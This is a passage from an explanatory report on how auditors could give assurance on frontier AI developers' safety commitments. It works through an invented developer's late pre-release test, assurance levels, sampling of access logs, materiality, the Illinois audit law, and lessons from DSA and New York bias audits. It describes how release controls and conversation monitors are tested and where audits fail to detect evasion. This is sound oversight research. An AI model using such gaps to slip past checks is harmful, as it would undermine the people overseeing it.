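One response is to keep the reports private. The IAASB's previous standard required practitioners to restrict each report to the parties who had agreed to the procedures, because others might misinterpret it. The IAASB dropped that requirement because many reports had to go to people outside the contract, though practitioners can still choose to restrict a report. Restricting reports on AI safety commitments would prevent misunderstanding by keeping the findings from the public, which seems a poor tradeoff when the commitments are public.

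It would be better to publish the whole report and control how Larkfield describes it. The engagement letter could require the company to use a fixed sentence whenever it mentions the work: "Accountants carried out eight checks, found two exceptions and gave no opinion on our safety."

### When to choose agreed-upon procedures

Agreed-upon procedures are the right first choice when the questions are about dates, names and numbers, and someone other than the developer can choose the checks. A government buyer or a large corporate customer is well placed to choose them because it knows which facts affect its decision and can refuse to buy if the developer will not provide access to the logs.

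Agreed-upon procedures also suit a developer whose commitments are still too vague for assurance. ISRS 4400 does not require suitable criteria, so the practitioner needs only clear procedures and access to the records. While the companies are still writing their minimum standards, an auditor hired under the White House accord could start by listing the models in use and checking whether the test logs still exist. The results would show which commitments need rewriting as criteria before anyone gives an opinion on them.

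Some developers had already promised outside checks of roughly this scope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of companies' policies, notes that Anthropic limited its outside reviews, due about once a year, to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could be done as agreed-upon procedures if Anthropic did not want the reviewer to conclude whether it had complied.

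A shared list of procedures would be more useful than one written separately for each developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, states that without agreed audit procedures for AI security, regulators cannot evaluate compliance and companies cannot demonstrate it. A regulator could write 20 procedures, publish them and require every large developer to commission them each year. Developers then could not choose the checks, and readers could compare exceptions across companies. The regulator would have to update the list often, because developers would soon learn to satisfy those 20 checks and might neglect everything else.

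Agreed-upon procedures would not satisfy the Illinois audit requirement on their own, because a practitioner who reports only findings cannot judge whether a developer has "substantially complied". They also could not replace the outside assessment of controls that the accord's signatories have promised, though they could help the signatories prepare for it.

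## Giving an opinion with limited or reasonable assurance

The government department that learned about Model D's late cyber test still had to decide for itself whether Larkfield had kept its promise. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner makes that judgment and signs it. The practitioner also chooses the checks, and must add more if the first ones reveal something unusual.

A practitioner can give a conclusion with either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material problem.

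### The work behind each level

Suppose Larkfield's management signs a statement that it completed the three required tests before each of its seven major releases during the year. A practitioner giving limited assurance might interview the head of testing, read the release procedure, compare Larkfield's table of test dates with the public release dates, and open the logs for two models. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would probably inspect all 21 logs, take the release dates from the deployment system, check whether anyone can edit a timestamp, and ask any outside testers to confirm when they finished.

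The IAASB does not define limited or reasonable assurance numerically. Limited assurance has to be "meaningful", which means it should raise readers' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential. It can range from just above that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports on the same commitment can rest on very different amounts of work. Readers can see this difference only in the summary of procedures, which is normally more detailed in a limited assurance report for this reason. The practitioner must also state there that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been.

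If a practitioner giving limited assurance learns of something that suggests a material misstatement, they have to keep working until they can either conclude that a misstatement is unlikely or confirm it. For example, if the criteria allow an error rate of 10 per cent and a test finds 9 per cent, the IAASB suggests that more work may be necessary. At Larkfield, a practitioner who heard about a server fault in May would have to open the log for Model D. This requirement would not help if nobody at Larkfield mentioned the fault.

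The IAASB does not accept missing evidence as a reason to change from reasonable to limited assurance, so a developer that asks for reasonable assurance and then cannot produce its logs is not allowed to switch to avoid an awkward report. A developer can, however, ask from the start for different levels on different commitments, such as reasonable assurance on its weapons tests and limited assurance on its staff training. This division seems sensible because the IAASB recognises that only reasonable assurance may be meaningful to readers when a wrong conclusion would have serious enough consequences for them.

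### Sample conclusions for one commitment

Accountants call a favourable conclusion without reservations "unmodified". The table gives sample conclusions about Larkfield's promise, each based on a different set of invented facts.

| Conclusion | What the practitioner found | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, reasonable assurance | All 21 tests ended before the releases | "In our opinion, Larkfield completed the three required tests before each major release during the year, in all material respects." |
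| Unmodified, limited assurance | Interviews and a few logs raised no concerns | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Larkfield failed, in any material respect, to complete the required tests before each major release." |
| Qualified, reasonable assurance | One test ended three days late | "In our opinion, except for the release of Model D before its cyber test ended, Larkfield completed the required tests before each major release, in all material respects." |
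| Adverse | Four of the seven models went out before their tests ended | "Larkfield did not keep its commitment to complete the required tests before each major release." |
| Disclaimer | Larkfield had deleted its logs for January to August | "We could not obtain enough evidence about Larkfield's tests, and we do not express a conclusion." |

A material breach leads to a qualified or adverse conclusion, and missing evidence leads to a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer. The choice depends on whether the problem is "pervasive". The IAASB calls a problem pervasive if it is not confined to particular aspects of the information, affects a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to readers' understanding. One late test out of 21 would usually justify only a qualified conclusion. But if Model D were the only model that year capable of attacking a well-defended network, an adverse conclusion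 might be fairer.

An unmodified opinion can confuse readers when a developer accurately reports its own breach. Suppose Larkfield states that it completed the tests before every major release except Model D. The statement is true, so a practitioner whose contract requires a conclusion on the statement can give an unmodified opinion and add a paragraph drawing attention to the breach. A hurried reader would see that the statement was "fairly stated" and assume that Larkfield had kept its promise. Customers and regulators should therefore ask for a conclusion on what the developer did.

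### Why sustainability reporting stayed at limited assurance

Most companies that get assurance on their sustainability reports get limited assurance. A large company has usually kept audited accounts for decades, but it may still record its water use in spreadsheets and collect its suppliers' emissions data by email. Reasonable assurance on such figures would be expensive, and the practitioner might not find enough controls to test. Habit is another reason, since the IAASB lets practitioners consider accepted practice and readers' expectations of a quick, cheap conclusion when deciding how much assurance is meaningful.

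The European Union's original sustainability reporting directive required the European Commission to adopt standards for limited assurance by October 2026 and, if a feasibility assessment supported it, for reasonable assurance by October 2028, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*. A 2026 directive known as Omnibus I cancelled the plan for reasonable assurance standards. Limited assurance remains compulsory for companies that have to report. The Commission now has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a standard for it, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026). The Commission opened a consultation on its draft in November, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026).

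The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* gives the purpose as simplifying companies' duties to make the EU more competitive. The EU's retreat from reasonable assurance is therefore weak evidence that it was unworkable, and better evidence that legislators can drop a promised second step once companies complain about the cost of the first. A legislator who wants reasonable assurance on AI safety commitments would do well to require it from the start, perhaps for only two or three commitments.

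### Assessing the risk of a wrong conclusion

A practitioner starts by asking where the developer's statement is most likely to be wrong. Financial auditors often express this as a formula:

*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on materially wrong information. Auditors can model it as the product of three components. Inherent risk is the chance that the information would be materially wrong if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work misses it. ISAE 3000 calls audit risk "engagement risk" and lists the same three components, but does not multiply them.

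Suppose the auditor puts the inherent risk of an early release at 80 per cent, because Larkfield's release dates are rigid and its tests often overrun. Larkfield's release software blocks untested models, but managers can override it, so the auditor puts control risk at 50 per cent. The chance that an early release happened and got past the controls is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. To keep audit risk at 5 per cent, the auditor needs a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5 per cent.

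If the auditor discovers that overrides leave no record, control risk rises to 100 per cent and the permitted detection risk falls to 6.25 per cent. The auditor then has to test more thoroughly, for example by inspecting every log instead of a selection. If an auditor giving limited assurance accepted an overall risk of, say, 15 per cent, the permitted detection risk with the original controls would be 37.5 per cent.

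Nobody can measure these percentages, and the IAASB describes the assessment of risk as a matter of judgment. Multiplying them can also be misleading, because the control tends to fail when Larkfield most needs it. A manager is most likely to override the software when a test is running late and a competitor has just released a model. An auditor who relied on quiet months would underestimate control risk. The formula is still useful for deciding where to spend time, but an auditor should not quote its result to readers.

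It is also less useful when the promise is about a control. If Larkfield promises that a monitor will screen every conversation, the auditor has to find out whether the monitor works, so estimating the risk that it does not adds little.

### Whether a control is well designed and whether it operated

A control can fail because the company designed it badly or because it did not operate, and an auditor needs different evidence for each. To examine the design of Larkfield's release software, the auditor could follow one model from its first test to its release and check whether the software also blocks previews for selected customers, whether it would accept an empty test log, and whether the person who ran the tests can also approve the release.

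To find out whether the control operated all year, the auditor needs evidence from the whole year, such as the history of the software's settings and a complete list of overrides. Watching the control block a dummy release in December would show that it worked then, but Larkfield might have switched it off in March to meet a deadline.

For reasonable assurance, the IAASB expects the practitioner to evaluate the design of relevant controls and check that the company has put them in place. Asking the staff is not enough. The practitioner must also test how the controls operated if they plan to rely on them or if other evidence would be insufficient. An auditor checking seven releases can inspect every log and rely less on the release software, but when a monitor screens millions of conversations, the auditor has no realistic alternative to testing the monitor.

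Some of the best evidence about whether a control works comes from occasions when it should have interfered with a release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest looking for documented cases in which a safety framework halted or changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved concerns in the board's minutes. If software meant to block releases that miss safety requirements never blocked one in a year of rushed releases, staff may have met every requirement on time, but the auditor should check whether the software was switched on.

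### Internal audit at AI developers

An internal audit team can watch tests run before an outside auditor arrives. Internal auditors check a company's governance and controls and report to its board, so that the managers they examine do not control their findings. The team may include employees, contractors or both.

Gomez and colleagues divide the work they might do at an AI developer into audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance (such as who may approve a release). They expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and cost the most, because models change and people keep finding new ways around safeguards. They expect findings about governance to last longest. In their illustrative annual plan, the team spends 100 days on the developer's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities and 80 on its incident response.

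An invented finding illustrates why early access matters. A developer's normal retention rules had deleted the conversations around an incident before anyone could investigate it. An internal auditor who found this in spring could get the rules changed, but an outside auditor who found it the following winter would have to report that the evidence was gone.

An outside auditor may use internal auditors' work after considering their objectivity, competence and methods. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit alone too close to the company to provide credible assurance. The outside auditor would be wise to repeat some of the internal team's checks, especially on releases the board was keen to see. The signatories of the White House accord have promised both an internal team and an outside auditor, so they could plan for this from the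 start.

### Sampling access logs

Suppose Larkfield's staff opened the files of unreleased models 40,000 times during the year, and the rules required a manager's approval each time. The auditor could check a random sample of these accesses for approvals, but would have to decide how large a sample is enough.

Let *p* be the proportion of accesses without approval. The chance that one randomly chosen access has approval is 1 − *p*. When the population is large, the chance that *n* of them all have approval is very close to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor first chooses a tolerable rate, the proportion of exceptions at which the control would no longer be acceptable. If the true rate is that high, the auditor wants at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing no exceptions:

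(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, the sample size is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. For 10 per cent, it is −2.996 ÷ −0.1054, or 28.4, so 29 items are enough. If all 59 accesses have approval, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of exceptions is below 5 per cent.

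Once the population is large, its size hardly affects how many items the auditor needs to test, so the same 59 would do for 4,000 accesses or 4 million. But the auditor must draw them at random from a complete list. If Larkfield's system did not record some accesses, no sample from its log would include them.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds no exceptions. With one exception in 59 items, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 7.8 per cent. An auditor who wants to allow for one exception should plan to test 93 items from the start. If the auditor instead tests another 34 items only after finding one exception in the first 59, and accepts the control if those 34 have no exceptions, the risk of wrongly accepting a 5 per cent rate rises to about 7.5 per cent.

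A sample with no exceptions can also miss many unapproved accesses. A tolerable rate of 5 per cent would allow 2,000 of the 40,000 accesses to lack approval, and a thief would need only one. Lowering the rate to 0.1 per cent would require a sample of 2,995 items and still allow almost 40 unapproved accesses. The sample therefore supports a claim that managers routinely approved access, but not a claim that nobody stole a model. For the second claim, the auditor could use a computer to compare all 40,000 accesses with the approvals, then check a sample of the approvals to see whether they were genuine.

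### Why sampling does not help with seven releases

The formula gives a sample size of 59, but Larkfield released only seven models. If one of them was released before its tests ended and the auditor picked three at random, the chance of missing it would be four in seven, or 57 per cent. An auditor who checked six would still miss it one time in seven. The auditor therefore has to check all seven, which is feasible with so few.

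Checking all seven releases removes the sampling risk for that year, but it gives little evidence of how reliable Larkfield's process is. A process that failed on 35 per cent of releases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing seven good ones in a row (0.65⁷ is 0.049). The auditor can report that Larkfield kept its promise seven times, but a customer who wants to know whether it will do so next year would learn more from the design of the release software and the list of overrides.

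### Materiality without a money total

Financial auditors often start by treating errors above a percentage of some total, such as 5 per cent of a company's pre-tax profit, as material. A safety framework has no such total, but the IAASB's general test still works. Under that test, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. What counts as material is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, since readers need the same information in either case.

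Larkfield completed 20 of its 21 tests (95 per cent) on time. An auditor who set a numerical limit of 10 per cent would ignore the late test, even though the public could use Model D for three days before anyone knew the final result of its cyber test. Most readers of the promise would want to know about that delay.

Larkfield promised to find out before release whether Model D was dangerous, and on 12 May it did not yet know. Because the late test found nothing dangerous, Larkfield might argue that the breach did no harm. That argument is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to use Model D now, but much weaker as an answer to whether Larkfield kept its promise.

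The error in Model F's published score is easier to judge. A six-point difference might be immaterial if both figures were well below the threshold for extra safeguards, but here the threshold lay between them. The IAASB's list of factors that can make an error material includes deviation from a threshold, the number of people affected, whether the error was intentional, and whether it affects compliance with the law.

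Small errors can also add up. One system card published a day late would probably not matter to anyone, but seven late cards might show that Larkfield does not take the deadline seriously. The auditor therefore keeps a list of all uncorrected errors, except clearly trivial ones, and considers them together at the end.

An auditor could settle much of this before starting work by listing which breaches would be material on their own. For Larkfield, these might be any release before a required test ended, any missing safeguard, and any score reported on the wrong side of a threshold. Lesser failures, such as late system cards, could be material only above a numerical limit. Regulators or large customers should see the list, because materiality depends on what readers need.

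The list of breaches that count as material should be short, because if every missing signature is material, no developer will get an unmodified opinion, and readers will stop distinguishing a developer with poor paperwork from one that skipped its tests for weapons-related capabilities.

### "Substantially complied" in the Illinois Act

The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to describe whether a developer has "substantially complied" and to report any "material deviations". The closest phrase in accountants' standards is "in all material respects". An auditor should be careful not to judge substantial compliance by the number of promises kept. A developer could keep 49 of the 50 promises in its framework but break the most important one by releasing a model without the safeguards against biological weapons.

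The Act also leaves room for a report that finds substantial compliance and then lists a material deviation. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor would normally give a qualified conclusion, which states the deviation in the same sentence as the finding of compliance. Auditors in Illinois could adopt the same form, so that a developer cannot easily quote one without the other in a press release.

The Act does not name a level of assurance, but reasonable assurance fits its wording better. A limited assurance conclusion, that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest noncompliance, hardly describes whether the developer complied. American accountants may have to give reasonable assurance anyway, because their attestation standards do not allow a review (their term for a limited assurance engagement) of compliance with a law.

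"Generally accepted auditing standards" is harder to interpret. The candidates include:

- the AICPA's standards for financial audits, which is the phrase's usual meaning;
- the AICPA's separate attestation standards, which cover compliance with laws and are probably the best fit for an American accountant;
- the US government's own auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, which cover financial audits and reviews of public programmes;
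- ISAE 3000, for a firm that works internationally;
- AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, and which deals with matters such as conflicts of interest and payment.

Opponents of the bill argued that none of this amounts to a standard for frontier models. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that companies "cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist" and that there were no certified auditors or established methods. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a Republican senator complained that an early draft would have let a next-door neighbour do the audit. Legislators then added requirements for the auditor, but the industry group TechNet still objected to the lack of national standards.

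*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the argument weak. Auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and they will check whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe. The law firm Cooley expects the audits to be harder, because developers will have to substantiate judgments about catastrophic risk and show that their mitigations work. Either could be right about a particular developer, because the difficulty depends on what its framework promises. An auditor can use ordinary methods to check a promise to finish three tests before release, but not a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

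NetChoice's objection conflates auditing standards with the criteria an auditor judges a company against, which accountants treat separately. Standards for how to do an audit, covering evidence, independence and reporting, already exist and apply to almost any subject. Suitable criteria for frontier safety are mostly missing, as is any shared practice on which breaches are material. The first auditors will have to settle many of these questions themselves, and two of them may well reach different answers. The state's emergency management agency could help by publishing guidance before 2028, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests. The most useful guidance would define "substantially complied", with examples.

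### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale made for AI developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, differ in how long the auditor stays, how much the auditor can see and how far the auditor trusts the company:

- AAL-1 takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. The auditor tests it through the kind of access a customer might have, with some extra information, and relies heavily on what the company says.
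- AAL-2 takes months and covers company practices too. The auditor interviews staff, reads internal records and repeats a sample of the developer's own tests.
- AAL-3 lasts for years, with full access to models and the authority to examine anything of concern.
- AAL-4 is designed to catch a developer that is actively trying to deceive the auditor, using inspections of its computing hardware and several independent teams.

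They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. Cost is a weak argument against AAL-2 for a large developer, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the Illinois audit duty begins.

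The scale's best feature is that each level comes with a list of what an audit at that level cannot detect. An AAL-2 auditor, for example, could miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud. Under the proposal, conclusions also lapse when the developer changes something important. This suits a product that may change every week, but there is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to trigger this.

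However, the term "limited assurance" can be confusing. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", but it covers one system for a short period, while limited assurance under ISAE 3000 could cover a whole company's release decisions for a year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. Accountants also choose the subject and the level of assurance separately, whereas higher AALs broaden the subject as they raise the level. A customer who wants high confidence in one narrow fact, such as the dates of seven tests, does not need years of access to everything else.

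### SOC 2, AIUC-1 and ISO 42001

Developers can already show their customers other documents, such as a SOC 2 report. This contains an accountant's opinion, normally with reasonable assurance, on controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is much stronger evidence because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

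AIUC-1 is the certification for AI agents in the joint offering that Desai described. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using other software, so customers can learn something from the technical tests about behaviour that a SOC 2 report does not cover.

ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate means a certifying body found that the organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk reviews met the standard. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* points out that ISO 42006, the companion standard for certifying bodies, does not cover assurance on individual AI systems and does not yet align with ISAE 3000 or SOC 2.

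| Document | What a reader can conclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 report | A short outside examination of one system found no glaring problem | Whether the company's practice matches its documents |
| AAL-2 report | The developer followed its procedures in the areas examined | Unsampled areas and determined fraud |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls in scope worked during the period | Whether the developer kept its safety framework |
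| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent met the standard, including its technical tests | How the developer decided to release the underlying model |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The organisation has a system for managing AI | Whether any particular model is safe or went through its tests |

A developer could hold all three commercial documents and still have released Model D too early. Gomez and colleagues found that developers commonly publish security certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO, but saw little evidence that outside assurance covered their safety frameworks. The certificates are worth having because good security helps prevent model theft, which is a serious danger. A customer who cares about the framework should ask for a report that names it as the criteria.

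### Whether readers notice the difference

In a 2025 experiment on sustainability information, MBA students noticed the difference between limited and reasonable assurance but adjusted their confidence too little, so readers may trust limited assurance more than they should.

With AI, readers may also mistake what the auditor examined. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that society may expect an audit to mean that an AI service is always correct and safe, when the auditor could examine only the company's internal controls. They base this on interviews and discussions among specialists and did not test it on readers, but a reader could easily take "reasonable assurance on Larkfield's safety commitments" to mean that Larkfield's models are reasonably safe.

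Auditing standards offer only partial protection. The IAASB lets practitioners who are judging materiality assume that readers know the subject reasonably well and will study the information with some care. That may be true of a bank's analysts reading about emissions, but probably not of a parent choosing a homework assistant. The IAASB also bars practitioners from reporting by a symbol alone, so a badge on a developer's website must come with a written report that readers can easily find, for example through a link.

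Few people will click on the link, so it would help to put the commitment and the level of assurance on the badge itself, such as "Tests completed before release: limited assurance, 2026". A developer's marketing department would probably prefer "independently assured", so the engagement letter should prohibit that wording.

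## Audits already required of online platforms and hiring software

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms to hire independent auditors every year, and a New York City law has required the same of employers that use certain hiring software. The DSA audits cover dozens of duties, some worded as loosely as anything in an AI safety framework, while the New York law is mostly about one ratio. Neither law was written for frontier AI, but auditors have published enough reports under both to show how broad duties and a single ratio work as audit criteria in practice.

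### How a Digital Services Act audit works

Under Article 37 of the DSA, platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated, such as Facebook and Google Search, must have an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The Commission designates those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The vaguest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require a company to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, public health and civic debate.

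The rules for auditors are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor must seek reasonable assurance on every duty that applies and give one of three conclusions:

- "positive", if the company complied;
- "positive with comments", if it complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion;
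- "negative", if it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who gives a disclaimer instead must explain why.

In the audit of risk mitigation, the auditor has to assess whether the company's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the company dealt with each risk before and after it introduced them. But the auditor must also base the criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who finds that a company met its benchmarks but thinks they need changing is supposed to answer "positive with comments", so the company still counts as compliant.

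Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that every first-round report except those on X and Wikimedia used ISAE 3000, an assurance standard the firms already used.

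### Google Play and its benchmarks

EY's audit of the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), covers June 2024 to May 2025. EY examined a signed statement from Google's management that the store had complied with the EU's Digital Services Act except in listed respects. Management was also responsible for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks". EY evaluated whether the requirements Google applied were appropriate, but warned that a different acceptable benchmark could produce a materially different measurement. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, likewise took responsibility in its audit report for interpreting unclear requirements and developing benchmarks.

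EY gave a qualified opinion, which counts as negative under the DSA. It examined some parts of Google Play's algorithms as evidence but gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". An AI developer's auditor could easily add a similar sentence about the developer's models, and many readers would miss it.

Google also decided which duties applied. For example, it treated the rules for online marketplaces as inapplicable because another Google company is the only trader on Google Play. The report lists the duties that Google considered inapplicable and gives its reasons, so an app developer who might dispute this decision would at least know about it.

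The audit was slow compared with the pace of AI development. EY signed its contract in January 2025, more than seven months into the audited period, and finished in late August. The second round of reports came out in late November, so the public waited almost 18 months to learn about Google's conduct in June 2024. A frontier developer might have replaced its main model several times in those months.

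### What auditors accepted as risk mitigation

Albert read the conclusions on systemic risk in all 19 first-round reports. Auditors mostly checked whether the company had a documented process for assessing risks, whether it had linked each risk to a mitigation, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the law. These checks are useful, but a company could pass them all with mitigations that do not work.

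The DSA also requires a new risk assessment before a company launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. They did not say whether a particular feature had needed one, because they would first have had to decide what "critical" meant. If an AI developer promises to retest a model after any "significant" update, its auditor would likewise have to decide what "significant" means or take the easier option of recommending a clearer policy.

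The auditors had some excuse, because they had no settled benchmark to use instead. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, complained that many platforms had defined benchmarks that were ambiguous or hard to audit. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counted the publication of these benchmarks among the reports' few useful disclosures. Readers can at least see how lenient a company's benchmarks are.

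FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had a separate assessment of its data risks but could not produce it. FTI also criticised X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk.

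So an auditor can reach a negative conclusion on a loosely worded duty, at least when the company has left out something any sensible assessment would include. FTI would have found it much harder to judge a thorough assessment that reached a doubtful answer.

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was unclear, that the Commission was still investigating X, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired a different firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The DSA does not require a company to keep the same auditor, and other EU rules make companies change auditors periodically, so the switch was not improper in itself. But the public lost a critical auditor and got little in exchange. The second report on X (2025) has 86 pages, while the first had 350, according to KPMG.

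### Withholding a conclusion during an investigation

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advised auditors that they should often withhold a conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating whether the company had complied with it. In the first round of audits, auditors did this for the systemic risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

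The group's reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. This isn't very convincing, because auditors can never be sure they have seen all the important evidence, which is partly why they give reasonable rather than absolute assurance. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That worry is understandable, but the disclaimers leave the companies under most suspicion with the least complete audits. Another critic, Daniel Holznagel, doubts that the disclaimers have a legal basis. The Commission had not formally taken a position by December 2025.

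### Two rounds of results

The table uses KPMG's figures for both rounds. The second-round figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), and the first-round counts of overall opinions follow from its percentages.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
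| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are of little use, because a company that fails one minor duty gets the same result as one that fails twenty. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, and KPMG describes them as showing steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, because companies had a year to fix their procedures. But the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion, and X had no negative conclusions after it changed auditors. The second round also included four platforms that had never had a DSA audit.

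The results varied by duty. On the duty to mitigate systemic risk, KPMG's second-round percentages correspond to seven positive conclusions, ten positive with comments, two negative and four withheld. Platforms did far worse on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how they can challenge the decision. On that duty, 43 per cent of conclusions were negative, up from 15 per cent a year earlier.

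Platforms probably do better in audits on protecting democracy than on sending emails on time because an auditor can prove that an email was late but has no agreed way to prove that a mitigation was inadequate. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no "substantive evolution" in how companies' second set of risk reports dealt with elections and civic debate. The groups reviewed the companies' own reports, not the audits, but their finding suggests that better audit results may partly reflect better paperwork.

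Auditors also treated similar situations differently. In the first round, the Commission had not yet published its official list of bodies for settling disputes between users and platforms, so nobody could fully test the duty to cooperate with them. Zalando's auditor gave a disclaimer, while other platforms and their auditors treated similar duties as out of scope or gave a positive conclusion. AI auditors will face the same problem when a developer promises extra safeguards for models above some threshold and no model reaches it that year. Drafters should require a separate answer, such as "not triggered", so that auditors don't count an untested promise as kept.

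Under the DSA, platforms can choose whether to sign certain codes of conduct, but those that sign must have their compliance audited. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that five of the seven platforms that had signed the code on hate speech included the results in their 2025 audits. The same rule would suit voluntary AI commitments particularly well. A legislator could apply it to the Seoul commitments, although some companies would probably then not sign the next set.

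### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

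*impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group*

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

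Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure.

Two auditors who group the same data in the same way should get the same ratio, whereas they could easily disagree about what is "reasonable, proportionate and effective". But the ratio depends heavily on the grouping. Suppose an employer uses a tool for two jobs, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. For the first job it advances 50 men and 30 women, and for the second 30 men and 50 women. Each job has a ratio of 0.6 for the less successful sex. If the auditor combines the jobs, the totals are 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, which gives a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example appears to merge data in this way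 across jobs and even employers.

Missing data can have a similar effect. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and 10 of 60 people who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.9 (45% divided by 50%). If all 60 were women, the tool would have advanced 55 of 160 women, and the ratio would be 0.69 (34.4% divided by 50%). Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 bias audits and found that accounting for missing demographic data could often bring a tool's ratio below 0.8.

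### The search for audits at 391 employers

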